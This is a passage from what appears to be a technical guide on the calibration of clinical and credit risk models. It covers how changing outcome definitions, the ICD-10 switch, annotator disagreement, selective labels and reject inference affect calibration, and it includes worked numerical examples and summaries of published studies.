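*Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?* (*Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, 2025) provides evidence on calibration from 475 logistic regression models, developed in seven databases to predict nine conditions, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis. The researchers defined most conditions in three ways: by any matching diagnosis code, by a code from an inpatient visit, or by a narrower list of codes. They then tested each model on data with a different definition, population or database.

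| What differed from the training data | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition only | Mostly stable | Unstable |
| Population only | Mostly stable | Unstable |
| Database | Unstable | Unstable |

The experiment measured mean calibration as the ratio of the average predicted risk to the observed rate. If a rule that counts only inpatient diagnoses finds half as many heart attacks, this ratio doubles. But the people at highest risk may be the same as before, which would leave the AUC almost unchanged. This probably explains why the AUC was more stable in the experiment than in the example with 2,000 patients, where the new cases mostly had low scores.

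Testing a model under several definitions can show whether the definition is responsible for poor calibration. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* tested cardiovascular risk models such as SCORE2 and QRISK3 on UK Biobank participants, first with each model's own outcome definition and then with those of other models. If a model is calibrated under its own definition but not under another, only the definition can explain the difference, because the people and the predictions are the same in both tests.

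### New codes for the same patients

In October 2015, the United States replaced its diagnosis codes, ICD-9, with the more detailed ICD-10. The number of codes rose from about 14,600 to 71,500, and 99.8% of diagnoses that month used the new ones.

*Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims from more than 18 million people. The mix of ages, sexes and insurance types barely changed that month, and the frequency of broad groups of disease was also nearly the same. But in two widely used systems that sort codes into narrower categories, the frequency of about 16% of the categories immediately rose or fell by at least 20%.

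Recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% in one system run by the US Department of Health and Human Services when it began to count a common type of heart attack that it had left out. A second government system already included that type, and its heart attack category showed no meaningful change. A model calibrated for the first system's category would have predicted only about 43 heart attacks for every 100 recorded after the switch, assuming its inputs stayed the same.

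Other patients moved between categories. The share of people in the first system's category for diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4%, or about 25 per 10,000, while the share in the category for diabetes without complications fell by about 22 per 10,000. ICD-10 has single codes for combinations such as diabetes with low blood sugar, and the system counts these as complications. Under ICD-9, a doctor could record the two conditions separately without putting the patient in that category.

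Models trained on the old codes became less accurate. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) trained networks on data up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke in people with coronary artery disease. The networks' AUC fell gradually over the following years, then rapidly between October and December 2015.

The codes served as both inputs and labels, so a change in either could have caused the fall. For heart failure, the inputs are the more likely cause. Ellis and colleagues found no change at the switch in how often heart failure was recorded, while Lee and colleagues found that several other codes in these patients' histories became about twice as common.

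### Labels from discharge codes and laboratory rules

Hospitals can also change how they use a code while the code stays the same. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports on models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury that were trained at two German hospitals and tested on later years, up to 2021. The AUC did not change significantly for any of the six models, and the calibration curves for kidney injury stayed stable. But at one hospital the curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at high predicted risks, and at the other the sepsis curve shifted slightly.

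The team took the labels for sepsis and delirium from discharge codes and those for kidney injury from the KDIGO criteria, which rely on laboratory values. They hypothesize that codes are more vulnerable to policy changes. They did test two other explanations, a smaller dataset and a lower incidence, but neither made the kidney-injury curves shift.

Some of the results fit the hypothesis less well. At both hospitals, delirium labels came from codes, but the curve shifted at only one. There, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although recorded sepsis was 1.7% in both years. New coding habits cannot make a fixed model issue more alerts unless they also affect its inputs. The team thinks that longer patient records probably contributed to the extra alerts. The shifts were also modest. The ECE did not clearly increase, and the models remained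 about as useful for treatment decisions.

### Choosing which definition to predict

The hospital has to decide which definition of the diagnosis to base its decisions on before it repairs the model. *Against reflexive recalibration* warns against adjusting a model without asking what made it miscalibrated. Recalibrating to a new definition may produce accurate probabilities of an outcome that matters less for treatment than the old one did.

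Suppose that missing a case under the old criteria does twice as much harm as a needless treatment, so doctors treat patients whose risk is above one third. Under the new criteria, the patients with a score of 20% have a risk of 38%, and the same rule would treat all 1,000 of them. But suppose that missing one of the added mild cases does only a quarter as much harm as a needless treatment. Measured in needless treatments, leaving everyone untreated then costs

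200 × 2 + 180 × 0.25 = 445

while treating everyone costs 620, one for each healthy patient. The doctors should leave this group untreated, as the old score and threshold would have told them. If they want to use the new probability, they need a new threshold as well.

### Relabelling old records

If the hospital needs the new definition, it can apply the new criteria to its old records. Recalibrating on the relabelled patients would change predictions of 20% to 38% and predictions of 60% to 62%. The AUC would stay at 0.62, but retraining the model on the new labels might raise it if the features contain signs of mild disease.

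Relabelling requires records of every measurement that the new rule uses. To apply Sepsis-3, Cohen and colleagues needed the times of blood cultures and antibiotic doses as well as the SOFA score. Their database recorded antibiotics infrequently before 2004 and did not give the year of each stay, so they had to exclude every patient from the older of its two record systems. If doctors ordered a required test only for patients they suspected of having the disease, relabelling will miss mild cases among the other patients.

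Old diagnosis codes are a poor substitute for measurements. Only 5% of ICD-9 codes have a one-to-one match in ICD-10, according to Ellis and colleagues, and an old code may lack the detail that the new one requires.

If the new criteria only add cases, staff who review charts by hand can save work. Patients who were ill under the old criteria are still ill, so staff need to check only those who were healthy. If the old rates are already well known, checking 100 of these charts at each score is enough to estimate the new rate with the formula to within about 7 percentage points at the lower score and 2 points at the higher one. With 100 charts from all patients at each score, the margin would be about 10 points for both.

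Reweighting old patients is not a substitute for relabelling them, because it leaves their diagnoses unchanged. Lee and colleagues gave more weight to old patients whose codes resembled those recorded after the switch. This raised one network's AUPRC for predicting heart failure a year ahead from 0.573 to 0.587. But in the example with 2,000 patients, reweighting would have no effect, because the mix of patients has not changed and every weight would be 1.

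### Storing the definition with each label

Mixing labels from two definitions in one dataset can produce probabilities that are wrong for both. If half the labels in the example followed the old criteria and half the new ones, the observed rate at the lower score would be 29%. The correct rate is 20% under the old criteria and 38% under the new ones.

To prevent this, the hospital can store the version of the definition with every label. For sepsis, the entry would include the criteria, the rule for the time of onset, and the version of the program that assigned the label. For diagnosis codes, it would also include the coding system and the table that sorts codes into categories. This takes little work, but the hospital has to start before the definition changes. The analyst can then use the stored version to identify which labels to redo or keep separate, though it doesn't correct any labels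 itself.

Published studies often lack this information. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (2014) reviewed 45 studies that tested existing models. In 17 of them, the researchers deliberately used a different outcome definition from the original, and in another six it was unclear whether the definitions matched. Of the 22 sepsis studies that Moor and colleagues reviewed, only two had published the code that assigned the labels.

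Methods of measurement and registration also change over time, which is partly why *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes every model as having an expiry date. If each label records which version of the diagnostic criteria was used, the hospital can at least tell when the recorded outcome stopped being the one the model predicts.

### Predicting the measurements themselves

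Another option is to predict the measurements behind the diagnosis and apply the criteria afterwards. Suppose a disease requires a blood marker above 8, and a model predicts a normal distribution for a patient's marker, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The patient's risk is 16%. If a committee lowers the threshold to 7, the same prediction gives a risk of 31%, and the model doesn't need new labels or retraining.

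This requires the predicted distribution to be accurate, especially near the thresholds. If the true standard deviation were 3, the risks would be 25% and 37%, even though the predicted average was right. When a definition combines several measurements, the model also has to predict how they vary together. If a patient has a 30% chance of meeting each of two criteria, the chance of meeting both can be anywhere from 0% to 30%. For sepsis, the model would also have to predict timing and doctors' decisions to order cultures and antibiotics, since Sepsis-3 labels depend on them.

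The approach also can't account for a future criterion based on a test nobody has used before. It suits diagnoses such as kidney injury, whose criteria rely mainly on routine laboratory values.

### When annotators disagree

For some diagnoses, the label is the judgement of people who read a scan or a patient's notes. The procedure for combining their judgements is then part of the definition. Suppose that 70% of doctors would see disease in one kind of scan, and 30% in another kind. If the doctors judge independently, the share of scans that end up with a positive label depends on how many of them vote:

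| Doctors who see disease | One random doctor | Majority of three | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 0% |

A hospital that replaces one doctor's reading with a majority vote of three has changed its definition of a positive diagnosis, even if every doctor applies the same criteria as before. Majority votes also push the rate of positive diagnoses among similar cases towards 0% or 100%, so a model calibrated to them will look overconfident to someone who compares its scores with individual doctors' judgements.

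*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured this effect on photographs with about 51 human labels each and on pairs of sentences with 100 labels each. For nine combinations of model and dataset, Dogah fitted one temperature to a single label per case and another to the full spread of human answers. The temperature fitted to single labels always gave a worse Brier score against the spread of answers. The average difference was 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs, where people disagreed more.

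Disagreement is probably only one cause of the larger gap. Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different data, and the test sentences were unusually ambiguous. On one of the two sets of sentences, the temperature fitted to single labels left an ECE of 0.15 to 0.24 even when the test used one label per case, so the model was already badly calibrated there by the usual measure.

The right target depends on how the hospital will use the score. If a panel of three makes the final diagnosis, the labels should come from panels of three. If a biopsy can later confirm or rule out the diagnosis, its result is a better label than any vote. If the score is meant to predict what a typical doctor would conclude, the hospital should keep the individual votes and calibrate to their distribution, as Dogah recommends.

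A hospital can calibrate its model to the distribution of doctors' judgements even if it can afford only one reading per scan. If a randomly chosen doctor reads each scan, then among scans with the same score, the share labelled as disease equals the average share of doctors who would see disease, up to sampling error. The assignment must be random because if difficult scans always went to the most cautious doctors, their labels would reflect only those doctors' judgement.

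## When outcomes are known only for approved cases

A hospital can in principle diagnose every patient its model scores, but a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because only borrowers can repay or default.

Suppose two people apply for the same loan. The bank's model gives one a 4% risk of default and the other 15%, and the bank approves only the first. Two years later, it records that this borrower has repaid. To build the next model, an analyst randomly splits all loans with a recorded outcome into training and validation data. The rejected applicant is in neither set, so whether that person would have repaid has no effect on the new model, its reliability diagram or its ECE.

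Let D equal 1 if the bank approves an application and 0 if it does not. The data have selective labels when the features X are recorded for everyone but the outcome Y only when D = 1. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, define the problem in this way for any set of decisions that lead to a recorded outcome. They note that lenders often treat the approved cases as if they were the whole population, a practice known as the "known good-bad" approach. A calibration test on those cases estimates

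E[Y | f(X) = a, D = 1]

but a bank that wants to use the model on new applicants needs E[Y | f(X) = a].

The same problem occurs outside banking. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot miss a court date. Doctors often confirm a disease only in patients they chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians have long studied this as verification bias, and that Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the general problem for machine learning in 2017.

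*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist but are hidden and outcomes that never occur. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test could show which. For a rejected applicant, the outcome Y has to mean what would have happened if the bank had granted a particular loan, because someone who could repay $500 might default on $5,000.

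### Bounds that need no assumptions

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the bank approves 60% of them. Of the approved borrowers, 5% default.

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Defaults among approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 500 | 450 | 9 (2%) | 50 |
| Self-employed | 500 | 150 | 21 (14%) | 350 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 30 (5%) | 400 |

If r is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants is

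0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × r = 3% + 0.4r

Since r can be anything from 0% to 100%, the rate lies between 3% and 43%. Approving more applicants under the same rule would make the 5% estimate more precise but would leave the range 40 percentage points wide.

A perfect reliability diagram on the approved loans does not narrow the range of possible true rates among all applicants. A model that scores salaried applicants at 2% and self-employed applicants at 14% has an ECE of 0 on the approved loans. Among all applicants, the true rate can be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8% for those scored at 2%, and from 4.2% to 74.2% for those scored at 14%.

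The range can be much wider in practice. Lending Club, an American lending platform, published its declined applications as well as its loans. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports 1,839,397 applications for 2014, of which the platform funded 223,102. Of those loans, 41,161 (18%) ended in default. Without assumptions about the declined applicants, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 90%.

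Selective labels can also make it impossible to tell which of two models is better. In an example from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), all cases have the same features, outcomes are recorded for only 25% of them, and half of the recorded outcomes are positive. A model that always predicts a positive outcome and one that always predicts a negative outcome are each wrong on half of the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is negative, the first is wrong for 87.5% of the population and the second for 12.5%. If every hidden outcome is positive, the error rates are reversed, but the records are identical in both situations.

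### When every kind of applicant has a chance of approval

The bank can replace the range with a single estimate if two conditions hold. First, the decision depended only on recorded features, apart from chance, so that approved and rejected applicants with the same features have the same risk. Second, there is overlap: every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. Let π(x) be the probability that the bank approves an applicant with features x. Then

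P(Y = 1 | f(X) = a) = E[D Y / π(X) | f(X) = a]

Among applicants with features x, the share who receive a loan and default on it is their approval probability, π(x), times their default risk. Dividing that share by π(x) gives the risk. This method is called inverse-probability weighting because it counts each approved loan 1/π(x) times, so that the loan also represents similar applicants whom the bank rejected.

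The bank approved 90% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones. Suppose approval was random within each group. Dividing each group's defaults by its approval rate then estimates how many there would have been if the bank had approved everyone. This gives 9/0.9 = 10 defaults among salaried applicants and 21/0.3 = 70 among self-employed ones, or 80 among all 1,000 applicants (8%). A model that gives everyone a score of 5% is calibrated on the approved loans, but its score is 3 percentage points too low for the full applicant pool. The model that gives salaried applicants 2% and self-employed applicants 14% is calibrated on both the approved loans and the full pool.

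This is covariate shift from approved applicants to all applicants, and the weights are density ratios up to a constant. They reduce precision in the same way, giving the 600 loans an effective sample size of 450.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives single estimates only under slightly stricter versions of the same two conditions. If unrecorded facts may have influenced approvals, it gives a range instead, and only for some measures of error. Mansouri also calculates a range, which depends on how far the first condition might be wrong. The analyst chooses a number Γ and assumes that, among people with the same features, the odds of default for rejected applicants are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for approved ones. In the example, Γ = 1 gives 8%, and Γ = 2 gives a range of 5.7% to 11.8%. The analyst cannot determine the right Γ from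 the recorded outcomes.

### When the bank uses a hard cut-off

Many lenders approve every applicant who scores above a cut-off and nobody below it. The first condition then holds exactly, because the recorded score alone determines who is approved. But π(x) is zero below the cut-off, so weighting fails, as it did for the hospital's patients aged 80 and over.

According to Bücker, the lowest credit score among loans funded on Lending Club in 2014 was 662, and 66% of declined applications had lower scores. Those lower-scoring applications numbered more than a million, or 58% of all applications. Weighting could not estimate the default rate for these applicants, even if it worked perfectly for everyone else.

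If a lender approves only applicants above a cut-off, any prediction below it is extrapolation and depends on the type of model. Suppose a bank lends only to people with a credit score of at least 680, and in its data the odds of default double with every 40-point drop in score. A logistic regression continues this pattern below 680, while a decision tree groups everyone below 680 with the riskiest approved borrowers.

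| Credit score | Observed default rate | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 720 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 680 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 640 | none | 18% | 10% |
| 600 | none | 31% | 10% |

Both models are calibrated on the bank's loans. The logistic regression is more plausible below the cut-off because risk probably continues to rise, but the bank has no repayment records there to support 31% over 20% or 50%.

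Researchers can mistake a model's predictions about rejected applicants for evidence of how those applicants would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia that was trained only on approved applicants. The researchers applied it to 264 rejected applicants, and it rated 256 of them high risk, 8 medium risk and none low risk. They concluded that the rejections had reflected real credit risk, although no outcomes existed for these applicants. The ratings show that the rejected businesses resembled approved ones that had trouble repaying. A lender that relied on similar indicators would reject such businesses whether or not they would have defaulted.

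### Reject inference and its assumptions

Lenders have tried to make up for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants since long before the current interest in machine learning. Their methods, known as reject inference, use the features of rejected applications, which are on file, to correct a model trained on approved ones. Each method has to make an assumption about the missing outcomes.

The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as having defaulted and retrains the model on all applicants. The model then learns to reproduce the old approval decisions. In the example, the estimated risk of self-employed applicants rises from 14% to 74%, mostly because the bank used to reject them.

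Augmentation is the credit industry's name for inverse-probability weighting. The analyst trains one model to predict approval, then uses its predictions to weight the approved loans when training a second model to predict default. Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, reviewed the earlier research and found no study in which augmentation brought a significant improvement.

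Other methods use the model's predictions to label rejected applicants. Hard cut-off augmentation trains a model on approved loans, scores the rejected applicants, and labels those above a chosen threshold as defaults. Parcelling sorts the rejected applicants into bands by score and labels a random share of each band as defaults. The share can equal the default rate of approved borrowers in that band, or the analyst can multiply that rate by 2 or 3 on the theory that rejected applicants are riskier.

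Self-labelling, or self-learning, does this in rounds:

1. Train a model on the approved loans.
2. Score the rejected applicants, and pick those with the highest and lowest predicted risks.
3. Label the high-risk ones as defaults and the low-risk ones as repaid, and add them to the training data.
4. Retrain the model and repeat.

The method treats the model's most confident predictions for rejected applicants as correct labels. If one of these labels is wrong, the next model learns from the error and may repeat it.

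Heckman's model, which economists developed for survey data, describes approval and default with two equations. The bank approves an applicant if z · γ + u > 0, and the applicant would default if x · β + v > 0. The vectors z and x are recorded features, γ and β are weights, and u and v stand for everything else that affects approval and default, respectively. The analyst assumes that u and v are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and estimates ρ together with the weights.

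Suppose that, among applicants who each had a 50% chance of approval, 1.8% of the approved ones default. If ρ = 0, the rejected ones would default at the same rate. If ρ = −0.5, meaning the bank tended to approve people who were safer than their recorded features suggest, 11.5% of the rejected ones would default. The method therefore relies on an assumed normal distribution in place of the missing outcomes. Mancisidor and colleagues report conflicting results for this method. Its critics find that it fails when the correlation is strong or many outcomes are missing, which is when a lender most needs a correction.

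The 600 approved loans in the example give very different answers depending on the method:

| Method | Estimated default rate, all applicants | Assumption in place of the missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Label all rejected applicants as defaults | 43% | None of them would have repaid |
| Augmentation | 8% | Applicants with the same features have the same risk, and all had a chance of approval |
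| Hard cut-off augmentation, threshold 10% | 38% | Everyone above the threshold would default and nobody below it would |
| Parcelling at the approved rates | 8% | Applicants with the same score have the same risk |
| Parcelling at twice those rates | 13% | The analyst's multiplier is right |
| Self-labelling until nobody is left | 38% | The model's confident predictions are correct |
| Heckman's model | 8% if ρ = 0, higher if ρ is negative | The unrecorded influences have a joint normal distribution |

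### A feature that the bank did not use

Another approach needs a shadow variable, a recorded feature that predicts default but has no influence of its own on approval. Such a feature can help an analyst estimate how strongly approval depended on creditworthiness beyond what the other features capture.

Bücker re-examined a 2013 study he had co-authored. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The original study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had almost no connection with approval. Bücker found that it had almost no connection with default either. Its test statistic for predicting default was 0.33, and he takes 10 as the minimum for a useful variable. After the correction, the data had an effective sample size of only 154.

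None of the bank's 13 features would have worked. Only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, with a statistic of 16.8, but it was also one of the strongest influences on approval. Bücker argues that this overlap is unavoidable when a bank chooses its approval criteria well, because the bank will already use any feature that predicts default. The six features he tested in the Lending Club data also failed.

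### An experiment with randomly approved loans

To test whether reject inference works, researchers need the outcomes of people whom a lender would normally reject, and few have had them. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, used data from Kreditech (later Monedo), a German company that made small consumer loans in Spain. The data cover 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones, and a random sample of 1,967 that the company approved without scoring, which represents everyone who applied. The default rate was 39% among the accepted borrowers and 66% in the random sample.

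The no-assumption bounds suggest that the accepted and rejected files are not in their true proportions. If they were, the lender would have accepted 69% of applicants, and the default rate among all applicants could be at most 58%, below the 66% in the random sample. A later paper on the same data puts the company's usual approval rate at 20% to 40%. At those rates, an overall default rate of 66% implies that 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. The random sample may also come from a different period or mix of applicants than the other files, so selection may not explain the whole difference between 39% and 66%.

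The team trained boosted decision trees with several kinds of reject inference. They tested each version separately on accepted loans held back from training and on the random sample. Their own method, shallow self-learning, uses a simple logistic regression to assign the labels and drops rejected applicants who are very similar to or very different from accepted ones.

| Method | AUC, accepted loans | AUC, random sample | Brier score, accepted loans | Brier score, random sample |
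|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.730 | 0.801 | 0.183 | 0.209 |
| Label them all as defaults | 0.733 | 0.680 | 0.182 | 0.228 |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.730 | 0.799 | 0.177 | 0.221 |
| Parcelling | 0.728 | 0.804 | 0.184 | 0.194 |
| Ordinary self-labelling | 0.730 | 0.806 | 0.176 | 0.184 |
| Shallow self-learning | 0.736 | 0.807 | 0.174 | 0.180 |

A lender that could evaluate only on accepted loans would have thought that labelling all rejected applicants as defaults was a slight improvement. But on the random sample, this method had the worst result on both measures, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.224 that a constant prediction of 66% would have given.

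The accepted loans made the Brier score look too good and the AUC look too bad. The AUC was probably low because the lender had already removed the most obviously risky applicants, and the remaining ones were harder to rank. The accepted loans were also useless for choosing among models, because across 28 variants of self-labelling, the ranking by AUC on accepted loans had a correlation of about zero with the ranking on the random sample.

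As a substitute, Kozodoi and colleagues propose a measure called kickout. It looks at the accepted borrowers whom a model would no longer approve after reject inference, and it adds credit for each one who defaulted and subtracts a penalty for each one who repaid. Suppose a model would approve 100 known borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted. If it drops 10 of the 20 defaulters (50%) and 16 of the 80 others (20%) after the correction, the kickout is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The ranking by kickout had a correlation of 0.41 with the ranking on the random sample. Kickout relies on rejected applicants being riskier on average than accepted ones, and it does not measure calibration.

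### How much correction helped

Five years later, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested more methods on the same data, along with bias-aware self-learning, an extended version of self-labelling. It labels only a random part of the rejected applicants in each round, adds more defaults than repaid loans, and stops when the estimated performance no longer improves. The table gives results on the random sample. The last column is the default rate among the applicants with the lowest predicted risks, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

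| Method | AUC | Brier score | Default rate if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaults | 0.668 | 0.235 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model, both equations fitted jointly | 0.744 | 0.212 | 30.2% |
| Heckman's model in two steps, with boosted trees | 0.803 | 0.183 | 23.8% |
| Augmentation | 0.804 | 0.184 | 23.5% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 0.180 | 24.0% |
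| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 0.176 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning would have avoided about 18 defaults per 1,000 approved loans, which is useful to a lender, but it improved the Brier score by only 0.006. The score of the model that ignores rejected applicants improved by 0.027 between the two papers, from 0.209 to 0.182, so ordinary modelling choices seem to matter more than reject inference. Neither paper reports calibration error, so it is unclear how much of either improvement came from better calibration.

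In simulations, the best versions of the model used labels for only about 3% to 9% of the rejected applicants. Methods that labelled everyone made the training data look like the whole population, but many of the labels were wrong.

In the simulations, a lender repeatedly approved the applicants with the lowest risk scores and retrained its model on the results. After 500 rounds, the default rate among the applicants it scored as least risky was 1.4% when estimated from approved loans, but 21% on a representative sample. Bias-aware self-learning recovered about a quarter of the performance that the lender lost by training only on approved loans.

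Estimating a model's performance proved more promising than improving the model. Kozodoi and colleagues call their method Bayesian evaluation:

1. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, such as the score from the model that the lender used at the time.
2. Draw a random label for each applicant from that probability.
3. Calculate the performance measure on the approved loans and the labelled rejected applicants together.
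4. Repeat with new random labels, and average the results until they stabilise.

The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) of each estimate, compared with the true performance on the random sample.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in default rate if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 3.6 points |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.128 | 0.035 | 3.2 points |
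| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 1.3 points |

Weighting hardly helped, as one would expect if the lender had approved almost nobody in large parts of the population. Bayesian evaluation was far more accurate. The team estimates that a lender would earn an extra $29.27 per loan by using it to choose an approval rate, compared with $2.97 for bias-aware self-learning. These amounts come from assumed loan sizes and interest rates. The larger one is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives the maximum benefit as 5.67 cents per dollar, or about $21 on its average loan of $375.

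Bayesian evaluation cannot test whether a model is calibrated for rejected applicants. If the probabilities in the first step come from the model under evaluation, the random labels will match its scores on average, however wrong those scores are. If they come from an older model, the comparison shows only where the two models disagree. The method worked for this lender because the old scores were close enough to the truth, which the team could confirm only with the random sample.

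### Approving a random share of rejected applicants

A lender can create the missing data by approving a few of the people it would otherwise reject. Suppose a bank rejects 4,000 of 10,000 applicants, and then chooses 200 of the 4,000 at random and lends to them on the usual terms. If 25 of the 200 default, the estimated rate among rejected applicants is 12.5%, accurate to within about 5 points. With a rate of 5% among the 6,000 regular borrowers, the rate for all applicants is

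0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 8%

to within about 2 points. Without the 200 loans, the bank would know only that the rate was between 3% and 43%. The bank does not have to model its past decisions, because it knows that each rejected applicant had a 5% chance of approval. Each of the 200 loans therefore counts 20 times. The estimate is valid even if loan officers had used facts that nobody recorded, because chance alone selected the 200.

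A sample of this size is enough to check mean calibration but not the calibration curve. Splitting it into ten score bands leaves 20 loans in each, so each band's default rate is uncertain by about 14 points. Van Calster and colleagues recommend observing 200 defaults for a curve, and the bank would have to make about 1,600 random loans to get that many.

The expense depends on how risky the applicants are. If Monedo's 1,967 random borrowers had defaulted at the same rate as its accepted borrowers, about 530 fewer would have defaulted. With the loan size and interest rate that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, and a loss of half the amount due on each default, those extra defaults cost about $117,000.

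Random approvals can harm borrowers as well as the lender. Those who default may face collection fees and a damaged credit record, and some would have been better off without the loan. Others benefit, since in the example 175 of the 200 repay a loan they would not otherwise have received. In bail decisions, much of the harm from a random release could fall on victims of new crimes, who have no say in the experiment. Random testing for a disease is easier to justify with a blood test than with a biopsy.

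A lender can reduce the losses by giving riskier applicants a smaller chance of approval, as long as it records each applicant's probability of approval and never sets it to zero. If it randomises only among applicants just below the cut-off, it learns nothing about those further down. It could also offer smaller loans, but would then learn only how often people default on small loans. The sampling has to continue as the applicants change. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a lender that keeps retraining only on its own approvals can end up with a worse model.

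Where outcomes exist but are hidden, an analyst can recover them instead of running an experiment. A hospital might link its records to those of other hospitals. Mansouri proposes starting with the cases whose outcomes are most uncertain and would most change the model's measured error, relative to the cost of finding them. He tested the rule by hiding known loan repayments. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about the model's largest errors, compared with 16% when he chose the cases at random.

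Lenders can sometimes buy credit bureau data on how rejected applicants handled other debts, but these records are a weaker substitute because a person may repay one lender and not another. When Kozodoi and colleagues labelled Monedo's rejected applicants by their bureau scores, the resulting model had a Brier score of 0.186 on the random sample, slightly worse than the 0.182 of the model that ignored those applicants.

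## When decisions depended on facts missing from the data

Weighting approved loans gives the right default rate only if the recorded features account for every systematic reason for approval. But loan officers often know things that aren't in the bank's database. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical recorded features, and half of them have a letter from a client promising steady work. The officer considers the letters, but nobody records them.

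| | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among approved | Rejected | Rejected who would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 500 | 450 | 18 (4%) | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| No letter | 500 | 50 | 7 (14%) | 450 | 63 (14%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 25 (5%) | 500 | 65 (13%) |

The bank knows only that it approved 500 of these applicants and that 25 of them defaulted. A model that gives the group a score of 5% is calibrated on the approved loans. But 13% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, so the rate for the whole group is 9%.

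The letter is an unmeasured confounder, a fact missing from the data that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A missing fact causes this problem only if it influences both. If the officer had decided based on mood instead of letters, approved and rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate.

Weighting fails here even though there is overlap, with half of the applicants with these features getting a loan. It counts each of the 25 defaults twice, for a total of 50 among 1,000 applicants, or 5%. If the bank had recorded the letters, weighting would have counted the 18 defaults 1/0.9 times each and the 7 defaults 10 times each, for the correct total of 90. More loans of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the approved loans look the same whether 5% or 13% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

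### Limiting how much a hidden fact can matter

Without any assumption about the rejected half, the group's default rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. The odds limit Γ narrows this range by keeping the odds of default among rejected applicants within a factor of Γ of those among similar approved ones. If p is the default rate of the approved applicants, the rate among the rejected ones is then between

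p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

With p = 5% and Γ = 3, these limits are 0.05/2.90 = 1.7% and 0.15/1.10 = 13.6%. Half of the group is approved, so the rate for the whole group is at least

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1.7% = 3.4%

and at most

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 13.6% = 9.3%

The true rate of 9% is inside this range because the rejected applicants' odds of default are 2.8 times those of the approved applicants. If the bank had chosen Γ = 2, the range would have excluded the true rate.

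| Γ | Lowest rate for the group | Highest rate for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| No limit | 2.5% | 52.5% |

The range also depends on what share of applicants the bank approved. With Γ = 3 and the same 5% default rate, the range would be 4.7% to 5.9% if the bank had approved 90% of the group, and 2.1% to 12.8% if it had approved 10%.

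The limit applies in both directions because the applicants that officers reject may be safer than those they approve. If the bank is confident that its officers did at least as well as chance, it can raise the lower end of the range from 3.4% to 5%.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The missing fact can also be the treatment a patient received. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a well-known case from 1997 research by Cooper and colleagues. Models trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. Patients with asthma died less often because they received more intensive care, not because asthma protected them.

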